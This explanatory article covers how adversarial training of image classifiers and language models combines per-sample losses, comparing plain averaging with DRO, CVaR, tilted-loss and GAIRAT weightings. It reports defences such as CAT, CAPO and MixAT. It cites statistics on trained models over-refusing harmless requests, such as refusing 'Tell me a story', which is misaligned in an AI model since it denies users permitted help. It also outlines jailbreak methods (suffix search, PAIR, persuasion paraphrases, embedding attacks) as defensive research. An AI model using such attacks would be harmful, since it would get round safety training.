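# Averaging and reweighting losses in adversarial training

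## How adversarial training works and where the average comes in

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer searches for changes to the training inputs that make the model fail, then trains the model to behave well on the changed inputs. The method was first developed mainly for image classifiers, which can mislabel an image they had labeled correctly after pixel changes too small for a person to notice. More recently, researchers have applied it to large language models, where the failure is usually a harmful answer to a request the model should have refused. Jailbreaks are altered prompts that produce such answers.

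Each altered example yields a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from the desired one. To train on many examples at once, the developer has to combine their losses into a single number, usually the plain average. Some researchers think this is a mistake, because a model that handles 95 in 100 harmful requests safely can have a low average loss and still fail badly on the other five, which are the ones an attacker looks for. They propose giving the hardest examples more weight. The main worries are that some hard examples are hard only because they are mislabelled or unlearnable, and that no weighting can help with a dangerous prompt missing from the training set.

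### A maximum inside an average

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Suppose there are n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. Write θ for the model's parameters, L for the loss, and S for the set of alterations δ open to the attacker, for instance every change that shifts no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Training then means solving

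$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta,\ y_i)$$

(Mądry and colleagues write the outer part as an expectation over the distribution behind the data. With a finite training set it becomes this mean.)

For image i, the inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any alteration in S can produce. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large neural network, so an attack algorithm approximates it. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random alteration and repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moving the result back into S if it has left. For a handful of images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were close together. This is decent evidence that the attack finds losses about as high as any gradient-based attack would, though it cannot rule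 out an isolated alteration with a much higher loss. The loss at the end of the search is the image's per-sample adversarial loss, ℓᵢ.

The outer step averages the ℓᵢ and adjusts θ slightly to lower that average. The old attacks were computed for the previous θ, so the cycle repeats with new ones. In practice, each update uses a small batch instead of all n examples, so each example's weight is one over the batch size.

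Adversarial training uses the worst alteration of each image, but then averages the resulting losses across images. Every image has the same weight, 1/n, whether its loss is 0.01 or 10.

The use of an average doesn't matter if training succeeds completely. As Mądry and colleagues point out, a model whose average adversarial loss is close to zero resists essentially every attack in S, because losses are never negative and so their average can be close to zero only if nearly all of them are. But training rarely gets that far. Their own model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of test images correctly under attack. When the average is well above zero, it could reflect moderate losses on every example or very high losses on a minority. Averaging has a sound rationale, since it estimates the loss on a new example from the same source as the training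 data, but that rationale is weaker when an attacker chooses the example.

### From pixels to prompts

A language model has no single correct label to defend, so the training data look different. Each item has three parts: a harmful prompt x, a desired reply y (often just a one-line refusal) and an undesired reply ŷ that goes along with the request. The attack alters the prompt so as to make ŷ as probable as possible. Training then pushes the model toward y and away from ŷ, which gives the per-sample loss

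$$\ell_i=\log p_\theta(\hat y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i)-\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i+\delta_i)$$

where δᵢ is the alteration that the attack found and p_θ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. The fit with the image formula is slightly loose: the attack maximises only the first term, so δᵢ need not be the alteration with the highest ℓᵢ. Most methods also add a utility loss on ordinary conversations, because a model that trains only on refusals can end up refusing everything. Across the harmful prompts, the ℓᵢ enter as a plain mean, just as they do for images.

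The inner search takes the most computation. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attack that appends m tokens to a prompt has to choose among Vᵐ combinations, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Tokens are discrete, so the attack can't move from one to another in small steps. However, the model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and embeddings vary continuously. An attacker who is allowed to alter the embeddings directly can use the same gradient steps that work on pixels.

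*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) measures the saving in computation against R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text during training. One R2D2 attack takes 2,565 forward passes through the model and 5 backward passes, while an attack on the embeddings takes 10 of each. A whole training run takes about 166 million passes with R2D2, 234,000 with the paper's CAT method and 553,000 with its CAPO method. But altered embeddings usually correspond to no text that anyone could type, so it was an open question whether training against them protects a model from typed attacks, which the paper set out to test.

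### CAT, CAPO and MixAT

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) is the direct translation. It runs ten gradient steps on the embeddings of each harmful prompt, applies the toward and away losses, and adds a utility loss on ordinary chat data. Xhonneux and colleagues used batches of 64 with seven ordinary examples for every harmful one, so each batch had only eight harmful prompts, each with an eighth of the weight. They also put thresholds on the toward and away losses, because models that had pushed the away loss very far tended to stop answering harmless requests. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut the success rate of a suffix-searching attack from 87.5% to 17.5%, but it cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, only from 90% to 77.5%.

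CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation) drops the utility data, so all 64 examples in its batch are harmful prompts. It compares the model being trained, under attack, with a frozen copy of the original model on the unaltered prompt. Let h be the amount by which training has increased the model's preference for the safe reply over the harmful one, measured in log-probability. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a setting. At β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, so the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss also penalises overshooting the target, which makes the model less prone to collapse into blanket refusal. A scheme that puts more weight on high losses will therefore usually favour prompts on which the model is still unsafe, but it can also favour prompts on which the model has overshot and prefers the safe reply by too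 wide a margin.

In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány and colleagues tried to fix CAT's weakness against rewritten prompts. Their method first paraphrases the harmful prompt, drawing at random on 40 persuasion strategies, and then runs the embedding attack on the paraphrase, so the search starts from a prompt that is already adversarial. By default, half of the batches use this combination and half use the embedding attack on the plain prompt. Generating attacks during training mattered a good deal. When the researchers instead generated them all in advance against the untrained model, the share of test prompts that at least one attack could break doubled to 25% on Zephyr-7B and rose from a quarter to just over half on Llama3-8B.

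MixAT and CAT differ in where the inner search looks. Neither changes what happens to the losses afterwards.

### Measuring success, and its price

For image classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly under attack. Robust error is the share it mislabels. For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully under attack. Another model usually judges whether an answer is harmful.

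An attack success rate depends heavily on the attack, the number of attempts, and the judge. In *MixAT*, PAIR broke a CAT-trained Llama3-8B on 70% of requests. It succeeded on only 13% when Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained and tested their own CAT version with other prompts and another judge in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. Comparisons are therefore safest within a single study. Small test sets also make the rates coarse. Xhonneux and colleagues and Dékány and colleagues each tested on 40 requests, so a single request changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

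Averaging over attacks can also understate how vulnerable a model is. Dékány and colleagues ran seven kinds of test on that CAT-trained Llama3-8B, one of which was the bare request. The success rates ranged from 0% to 70%, with a mean of about 23%, but for 82.5% of the requests, at least one of the seven worked. They call this last figure the "at least one" attack success rate, and it is much closer to what a patient attacker would experience.

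Adversarial training harms a model mostly by causing over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Papers often measure this with two tests. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface, and Harmless, which Xhonneux and colleagues wrote, has 40 innocent requests phrased as commands, like the harmful training prompts. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when the user asked politely. Multiple-choice exams largely fail to detect over-refusal. In *MixAT*, Llama3-8B's score on the general-knowledge exam MMLU fell from 60.8% to 59.1% after MixAT training, while the share of XSTest prompts that it answered fell from 98% to 40%. Lower attack success is therefore weak evidence for a weighting scheme unless its effect on harmless requests has also been measured.

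Another problem is robust overfitting, in which performance under attack gets worse on test data while still improving on training data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found it on every image dataset they tried. On CIFAR-10, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Ordinary training of deep networks seldom behaves like this, so people had usually trained for as long as they could.

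Stopping training early fixed the problem. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a more elaborate method that had reported 43.4% and had looked like a substantial advance. Similarly, a new weighting may beat the plain average only because the plain-average model was trained for too long.

### Continuous adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training on language models now usually uses embedding attacks, and a theory of why this works is starting to develop. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied a much simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper bound on its error under input attacks, and the bound shrinks as the embedding attacks in training get larger. This result extends to real models only by analogy. In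 their experiments on real models, continuous adversarial training (CAT) cut the success rate of a suffix search on Vicuna-7B from 84.6% to 12.6%, but the rate at which a judge model preferred Vicuna's answers to those of a fixed reference model also fell, from 77% to 37%. For Mistral-7B, that preference rate fell from 91% to 16%.

The protection is also less consistent than early tests suggested. Hu and colleagues found that a suffix search had only a 4% success rate against Llama3-8B trained with CAT, but at least one of their attacks succeeded on 88% of harmful requests. Nearly all of these successes came from fluent prompts that a diffusion language model had written to fit a harmful reply. For a MixAT variant, the overall figure was 77%. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in the training data, which they address by sampling new harmful prompts.

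Similar complaints appear in work on latent adversarial training, a closely related method that alters the model's inner layers instead of its embeddings. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to adversarial samples that cover too narrow a range of behaviour. The computation required also remains a concern, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) offers a lighter alternative to retraining all of a model's parameters.

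Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, point to a different problem, which is that a model trained on one stock refusal may fail to return to refusing once it has begun to comply. They train the attacked model to match, token by token, what the same model would do given the unaltered prompt. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack still worked on 8% of requests, compared with 96% for a publicly released model with latent adversarial training. Over-refusal remained a problem, as the model answered 44% of XSTest prompts, down from 80% before training. The loss is still an average, but for attacked prompts it includes only replies that a judge model has scored as harmful, so prompts that the model already handles safely have no weight.

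That is already a crude departure from equal weights. But existing methods still typically give every per-sample adversarial loss the same weight, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a worst-case weighting called WARDEN.

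## One batch of losses under equal and unequal weights

Zhang and colleagues argue that a plain average can neglect rare, high-loss examples. How much it does so depends on how rare those examples are and on the shape of the loss. Arithmetic on one small batch shows most of this dependence.

Suppose a batch has eight attacked examples, seven with a loss of 0.2 and one with a loss of 3.0. If the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, then p is about 0.82 on each easy example and 0.05 on the hard one. With an equal weight of 1/8 on each example, the mean loss is 4.4/8 = 0.55. Eight examples with a loss of 0.55 each would have the same mean, but the model would assign the correct answer a probability of about 0.58 on every example.

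### The hard example's share of the gradient

The hard example accounts for 3.0/4.4, or 68%, of the total loss. But training adjusts the parameters according to the gradient of the loss, so its share of the gradient matters more. Let z be the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one. With two possible answers, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the slope of the loss is

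$$\frac{d}{dz}\left(-\log p\right)=-(1-p)$$

So each example pushes its own margin upward with a strength of 1 − p. This is 0.18 for an easy example and 0.95 for the hard one, which therefore supplies 0.95/(0.95 + 7 × 0.18), or about 43%, of the total push. Its weight is only 12.5%, but the log loss already favours hard examples to some extent. (The shares leave out how strongly each margin responds to the parameters. Pushes from different examples can also reinforce or cancel one another.)

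An example with a 43% share is hardly neglected. But its share falls to about 5% if it is the one hard example in 100 and the other 99 still have losses of 0.2, and to about 0.5% if it is one in 1,000. In that case, nearly all of the gradient comes from examples the model already handles fairly well.

The shape of the loss makes this worse, because the push can't exceed 1 however high the loss goes. If the hard example's loss rises from 3 to 10, the model's probability of answering correctly falls from one in 20 to one in 22,000, but the push grows by only about 5%. Training on the average loss is therefore slow to fix the hard example, both because the example is rare and because its push levels off as its loss grows.

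A hard example's share of the gradient depends on the shape of the loss. The CAT loss has a constant slope with respect to the log-odds between the harmful reply and the safe one. Apart from the effect of CAT's thresholds, a badly unsafe prompt therefore contributes no more gradient than a nearly safe one, and the hard example's share is exactly one eighth. The slope of CAPO's squared loss grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so with the same eight losses, the hard example would supply 36% of the gradient, or 50% if its loss were 10. On this reasoning alone, reweighting should help CAT more than CAPO.

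### Letting the worst case set the weights

A developer could simply decide to count hard examples three times. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) derives the weights from a stated worry instead, namely that the data the model will face could differ from the training data by up to some limit. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define it as minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution within a set around the training distribution. For n training examples with losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, this means solving

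$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge 0,\ \ \sum_i q_i=1,\ \ D(q\,\|\,u)\le\varepsilon$$

where q is a set of weights, u is the set of equal weights 1/n, D is a divergence that measures how far q is from u, and ε is the radius. At ε = 0, only equal weights are allowed and the objective is the ordinary average. If ε is large enough, all the weight can go to the single highest loss.

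DRO adds a maximum over how much each example counts to the attack's maximum over alterations. A training step runs the attack, computes the losses, finds the worst weights for those losses, and then takes a gradient step with the weights held fixed. Finding the weights usually takes very little computation compared with the attack. The form of the weights depends on the choice of divergence.

**KL divergence.** Here D(q‖u) = Σ qᵢ log(n qᵢ). To find the worst weights, put a multiplier τ on the divergence limit and another, μ, on the requirement that the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to qᵢ to zero gives ℓᵢ − τ(log(n qᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0, and therefore

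$$q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

The multiplier τ is the temperature. In the batch of eight, only the gap of 2.8 between the two loss values matters, because the hard example gets e^(2.8/τ) times the weight of each easy one. At τ = 1 that factor is about 16, which gives the hard example a weight of 0.70. At τ = 5 the factor is 1.75 and the weight is 0.20.

The same weights come out of a single smooth formula. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, studied the "tilted" loss

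$$\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\ell_i/\tau}\right)$$

Li and colleagues write t for 1/τ. The gradient of their expression is the sum of the individual gradients with exactly the weights above, so a developer can replace the mean with this expression and leave the rest of the training code unchanged. For the eight losses, the expression equals 0.65 at τ = 5 and 1.28 at τ = 1. It approaches the mean of 0.55 as τ grows and the maximum of 3.0 as τ shrinks to zero. When τ is large, it is close to the mean plus the variance of the losses divided by 2τ, so mild reweighting penalises uneven losses. Li and colleagues also allow negative values of t, which favour low losses and can suppress outliers.

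**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average of the worst fraction ρ of the losses. It fits the DRO form if each weight is capped, with qᵢ ≤ 1/(ρn). The worst permitted weighting then gives the highest losses the maximum weight until the weights sum to 1. For the worst quarter of eight examples, the cap is 0.5, so half the weight goes to the hard example and half to the easy ones, whose losses are tied. The CVaR is (3.0 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6.

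An equivalent form, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, take as their starting point, avoids sorting the losses:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\min_{c}\left\{c+\frac{1}{\rho n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-c)_+\right\}$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. At c = 0.2, the expression for the batch equals 0.2 + (1/2) × 2.8 = 1.6, the same as before. The best threshold c is at the boundary of the tail, and losses below it do not affect the gradient.

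Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained language models to respond consistently when the same prompt text is divided into different tokens. They sampled several divisions and trained only on those with the highest losses. Dropping the low losses saved computation but had no detectable effect on robustness. This is a limited test of reweighting because they selected among versions of a prompt with identical text.

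**Chi-square divergence.** Levy and colleagues define this as the sum of (n qᵢ − 1)² over the examples, divided by 2n. The penalty is quadratic, so its derivative is linear, and the same calculation as for the KL divergence gives

$$q_i\propto(\ell_i-\eta)_+$$

for some threshold η that depends on the radius. At η = 0, each weight is proportional to the loss itself, and the hard example gets 3.0/4.4 = 0.68. This is equivalent to minimising the mean of the squared losses. A positive threshold drops the lowest losses altogether, while a negative one brings the weights closer to equal.

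For each rule, the table gives the hard example's weight, its resulting share of the gradient under the log loss, and the weight it would have if its loss were 6.0 instead of 3.0.

| Rule | Weight at loss 3.0 | Share of gradient at loss 3.0 | Weight at loss 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.125 | 43% | 0.125 |
| KL, τ = 5 | 0.20 | 57% | 0.31 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.29 | 69% | 0.29 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0.50 | 84% | 0.50 |
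| Chi-square, threshold 0 | 0.68 | 92% | 0.81 |
| KL, τ = 1 | 0.70 | 92% | 0.98 |

Most of the spread comes from how strong each setting is, so the table doesn't show that one divergence is harsher than another. At a radius of 0.1, the chi-square rule would give the hard example a weight of 0.27, close to the 0.29 under KL. The last column better shows how the rules differ. With a fixed temperature, KL weights grow exponentially with the loss, so one extreme example can receive most of the batch's weight. Chi-square weights with a fixed threshold grow only linearly, and under CVaR an example already in the tail gains no weight when its loss rises.

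### Fixing the radius or fixing the temperature

The KL row with a radius of 0.1 has the same weight in both columns, which may look like a mistake. If the hard example has weight w and the other seven share the rest equally, the divergence is

$$w\log(8w)+(1-w)\log\frac{8(1-w)}{7}$$

The losses don't appear in this expression. Setting it equal to 0.1 gives w ≈ 0.29, which is the most weight the hard example can have, whether its loss is 3 or 300. The temperature needed to reach that weight does depend on the loss. It is about 2.6 when the loss is 3.0 and about twice as high when the loss is 6.0. Putting all the weight on one of the eight examples would require a radius of log 8, or about 2.08. Zhang and colleagues chose radii between 0.05 and 0.8, depending on the model and the training method. For this batch, a radius of 0.05 would limit the hard example's weight to 0.24, and a radius of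 0.8 would limit it to 0.67.

A fixed radius thus protects against one enormous loss dominating the update, but it also gives examples very unequal weights when their losses are nearly equal. Suppose seven losses are 0.20 and the eighth is 0.21. The worst weighting within a radius of 0.1 still gives the eighth example a weight of 0.29, because the objective uses the worst weights available even when they barely raise the loss. A fixed temperature of 2.6 would leave the weights almost equal. WARDEN adds a small penalty on divergence that sets a minimum temperature. With a minimum of 0.1, the eighth example's weight would be 0.14.

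A developer therefore has to decide whether "hard" means a high loss in absolute terms or only a higher loss than the rest. With a fixed radius, the weighting always emphasizes the highest losses, even late in training, when the remaining differences may be mostly noise.

### What a minibatch leaves out

The calculations so far treat the eight examples as the whole training set. In practice, developers usually compute the weights within each small batch, so an example's weight depends on which other examples are in the batch. At τ = 1, an example with a loss of 1.0 gets a weight of 0.24 if the other seven examples in its batch all have losses of 0.2. If one of those seven is replaced by an example with a loss of 3.0, the weight falls to 0.09, below the 0.125 it would get under plain averaging.

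A more serious problem is that most batches contain no example from a rare tail. Suppose one example in a dataset of 1,000 has a loss of 3.0 and the rest have losses of 0.2. If the developer computes KL weights with a radius of 0.1 over the whole dataset, the hard example gets a weight of 3.7% instead of 0.1%, and its share of the gradient rises from 0.5% to 17%. If the developer instead computes the weights within batches of eight, every loss is 0.2 in 124 of the 125 batches, so the weights there are equal and reweighting does nothing. In the remaining batch, the hard example gets a weight of 29%. Over a full pass through the data, its average weight is only 2.4 times what it would be under plain averaging, and its share of the gradient is 1.2%.

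No weight inside a batch can exceed 1, so reweighting within batches can multiply an example's average weight by at most the batch size. The published CAT recipe has eight harmful prompts per batch, so its limit is a factor of eight. For comparison, *Safe Start* (2026), which studies optimisation under rare catastrophic events, balances expected loss against an extreme-risk term. One of its formulations weights that term by the reciprocal of the tail probability, which is 1,000 for an event with a probability of one in 1,000.

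Levy and colleagues proved that the robust loss averaged over random batches is never higher than the robust loss on the full data. With the 1,000 examples above, the CVaR of the worst 1% is 0.48, because the tail consists of the hard example and nine easy ones. In a batch of eight, 1% is less than one example, so the batch's CVaR is its highest loss, which averages 0.22 across batches. For CVaR, their bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ρn), where n is now the batch size and ρn is the average number of tail examples in a batch.

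Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, and the bias was fairly small for nearly all batch sizes above 10. Batches of between 50 and 5,000 also reached a good solution with 9 to 36 times less computation than the full-data method. The batch objective and the full objective differed in value, but the classifiers that minimised them were more alike than the researchers had expected. These results suggest that small batches are adequate for moderately sized tails, but they provide little evidence about a failure that appears in one batch out of 125.

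One way round the limit is to draw hard examples more often. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) did this with an algorithm that picks half of its examples uniformly at random and half according to weights that grow with past losses. They tested it on a face detector. Once ordinary training had reduced the error to 0.13%, a batch of 64 would contain a misclassified image only about once in twelve steps (they put it at fifteen). With their sampling, they expected about 32 useful images in every batch. The network made no training errors after 30 passes through the data, while ordinary training still produced some after 14,000. Test error was 0.14% with their sampling and 0.35% with ordinary training.

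Those are large gains, but the setting was favourable. The researchers kept only images that a previously trained network labelled correctly, so no effort was wasted on impossible examples, and they trained without an attack. In adversarial training, the stored loss for an example dates from the last time the attack ran on it, and the model has changed by the time the example is drawn again. Keeping the losses current would mean running the attack on examples that the developer may then not use.

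### Underweighted compared with what?

Equal weights are right if the training examples are a fair sample of the inputs the model will receive in use and every unit of loss matters equally. A hard example that is one in 1,000 in training will then be one in 1,000 in use, so giving it 4% of the weight would overweight it. There is also a standard argument that driving the training loss very low is pointless because the sampling error in the data is larger than the improvement. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler set out this argument and then dispute it.

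Their reply is that developers often want good performance on both typical and rare cases. A detector might learn from typical photographs that a face is an ellipse with eye-like marks, and then mistake a watermelon for one. If rare cases make up 1% of the data, a model with an average error of 1% could be wrong on every rare case. They also proved that a few rare examples can be enough to fix this, because the typical examples eliminate most of the rules the model might have learned and the rare ones are only needed to choose between those that are left. However, training has to continue until the model gets the rare examples right, and minimizing an average loss that is already low does little to correct the remaining errors.

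Levy and colleagues provide some evidence on the effects of such a shift of emphasis. In one experiment, they added 600 typed digits to 60,000 handwritten ones. DRO reduced the loss on the worst-performing subgroup by 17.5% to 27%, with little or no harm to the average. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy on the ten worst classes rose by about 4 points, but average accuracy fell by about 1 point and average loss rose by up to 10%. Neither experiment involved attacks, but the ImageNet result is what one would expect when a model has limited capacity. Whether the trade is good depends on who will choose the inputs.

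It is hard to call a set of harmful training prompts a fair sample, because researchers write or collect them, and the number of prompts on a topic reflects their choices. If they add ten paraphrases of a request that the model already refuses, the average loss falls and every other prompt gets less weight, though the model is no safer. Weighting the prompts equally is therefore also a choice, and "underweighted" has to be defined relative to the prompts that attackers will use, or to the harm that would follow if the model complied.

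### Rare failures at deployment scale

A common reason given for caring about the tail is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that never appears in testing can therefore be common in use. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Many queries that seem to fail as attacks have a small but nonzero probability, so an attacker who keeps resampling will eventually succeed.

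To forecast the worst of these probabilities, they applied a double-logarithmic transformation, fitted a line to the ten highest in a small test set, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities, so its forecast depended largely on ordinary queries, which are evidently a poor guide to a model's worst behaviour. It underestimated the highest probability in 72% of the misuse tests, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the ten highest.

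It is tempting to conclude that at this scale the average must be the wrong thing to minimise. That doesn't follow. Jones and colleagues define aggregate risk as the chance of at least one harmful reply when each of n queries gets a single reply. Let pᵢ be the elicitation probability of query i, and let its loss be the log loss on a harmless reply, ℓᵢ = −log(1 − pᵢ). Then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)=1-\exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\right)$$

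The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the losses, and so only on their average. If the eight examples were eight queries, the chance of at least one failure would be 99%, and it would be exactly the same with eight losses of 0.55. A developer who fears even one failure, and expects queries like those in training, should minimise the plain average. Scale just means that the average has to be extremely small. To keep the chance of any failure in a million queries below 1%, it would have to be about 0.00000001. (Actual training losses usually score one particular safe reply, so they match this formula only roughly.)

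The tail matters more when an attacker can find a prompt that works and reuse it. Jones and colleagues call the highest elicitation probability among a set of queries the worst-query risk. In the original batch, the hard prompt produces a failure 95% of the time. With eight losses of 0.55, no prompt does so more than 42% of the time. Equalising the losses helps against an attacker who has one attempt, but much less against one who can retry freely, because at least one of five attempts with a 42% prompt will succeed 94% of the time.

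Reweighting also helps little when the risk is spread across many queries. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high even though no individual query had a high elicitation probability. There are then no unusually high losses to emphasise, and the developer has to reduce all of them. The forecasts are also limited because they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

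Another reason to weight losses unequally is that some failures do far more damage than others. Chen and colleagues argue that the average is an inadequate target in high-stakes uses because one catastrophic error can dominate the total harm. They apply CVaR to the toxicity of language-model outputs as well as to financial losses. CVaR is harder to estimate than the average because it depends on the worst losses, which a developer observes least often. In their setting, where a system adjusts itself as data arrive, the error bound for CVaR shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations, whereas comparable bounds for the average shrink as one over the number of observations.

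The argument from severity also requires a loss that measures severity. Toxicity scores measure it to some degree, but the losses in adversarial training measure how likely the model is to give the wrong reply, so a prompt that elicits a mild insult can have a higher loss than one that elicits dangerous instructions. All of the weighting rules above would then give more weight to the prompt that elicits the insult.

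## Weighting easily attacked images: GAIRAT and the test that reversed its gain

The weighting rules so far all measure how hard an example is by the size of its loss. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), Jingfeng Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead counted how many steps an attack needed before the model mislabelled an image, and gave the most weight to the images that needed the fewest. Their method, GAIRAT, appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven percentage points. The following year, other researchers made a small change to the attack, and GAIRAT's accuracy fell below that of ordinary adversarial training.

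### Guarded and attackable images

The argument for GAIRAT starts from model capacity, which is roughly how complicated a pattern a network can fit. Large image classifiers can fit an ordinary training set perfectly, so they seem to have capacity to spare. Adversarial training requires much more capacity because the model has to correctly label every small alteration of an image, and an image has so many pixels that the number of such alterations is enormous. When Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs (passes through the data), the networks hardly reached zero error on attacked training images. Adding parameters helped only modestly. When pixels could change by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit, an 18-layer network had trouble fitting even the unaltered images.

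If a model's capacity is limited, the developer should use it on the images that matter most. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call an image "guarded" if it is far from the boundary between classes, so that attacks rarely succeed on it, and "attackable" if it is close. The number of guarded images grows during training and jumps when the learning rate first falls. Under equal weights, they argue, this majority dominates the updates, which then mostly reinforce what the model has already learned. They blame the same imbalance for robust overfitting, which they say GAIRAT relieves.

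The part about the majority restates the earlier arithmetic about rare hard examples. The capacity premise is less certain. According to the paper itself, a network can approach zero adversarial training error if it has enough parameters or trains for long enough, so a failure after 100 epochs could come from slow training. Robust overfitting is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the premise, since a model that overfits is still improving on its training images.

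### From attack steps to weights

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary with projected gradient descent (PGD), the same attack that produces the training examples. The attack takes K steps, usually ten. Before each step, the algorithm checks whether the model still labels the image correctly, and κ is the number of checks that the image passes. An image that the model mislabels without any attack has κ = 0. The weight before normalisation is

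$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

where λ is a setting. At λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is almost exactly 1 for κ = 0, 0.98 for κ = 3, 0.5 for κ = 5, 0.02 for κ = 7 and 0.00005 for κ = 10. A lower λ is harsher (at λ = −1, the weight for κ = 5 drops to 0.12), and as λ goes to infinity the weights become equal.

The algorithm then divides each weight by the sum for the batch. In a batch of eight with one image at κ = 3 and seven at κ = 10, the image at κ = 3 gets 99.97% of the weight. The most uneven KL weighting in the earlier table gave its hard example 70%. If all eight images have κ = 10, each gets an eighth. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that about four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2, so training depended largely on the remaining fifth.

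This formula is not derived from a worst-case argument. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call the choice of weights an open question, and they chose the tanh curve over a straight line and a gentler S-shaped curve because it gave the best robust accuracy. They also do not consider outliers. A mislabeled image will often have κ = 0 and so get the largest weight.

Early in training, the boundary between classes is still mostly arbitrary, so κ means little. GAIRAT therefore weights all images equally during an initial burn-in period, which lasted 60 of the 120 epochs in the main experiment. A shorter burn-in gave higher robust accuracy under PGD but slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images.

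### The blocking effect

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues find hard examples by counting steps instead of using the loss, which they argue is a poor guide in adversarial training. In ordinary training, they say, the loss identifies hard examples because it is large for images near or across the boundary and close to zero for the rest. In adversarial training, the attack searches for high-loss alterations and the model learns to prevent them, so the remaining losses no longer separate important images from unimportant ones. They call this the blocking effect.

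If this effect is strong, it is a problem for every loss-based scheme, including the DRO weights of the previous section. But the paper gives only a verbal argument for it, with no experiment that isolates it, and later evidence suggests it is weak at best. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) measured margins on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, where the margin is the model's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. After ordinary adversarial training, the images formed two distinct groups, one with small margins and one with large margins. The loss depends closely on the margin, so it should still have differed between the groups.

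### A seven-point gain

The main experiment used a large wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, GAIRAT classified 53.76% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20), against 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. On unaltered images, it scored 85.49% against 86.62%. These figures are medians of five runs, from models that had trained past their best point. When Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint instead, GAIRAT's gain under PGD-20 was a little smaller, with 57.81% accuracy against 51.96%.

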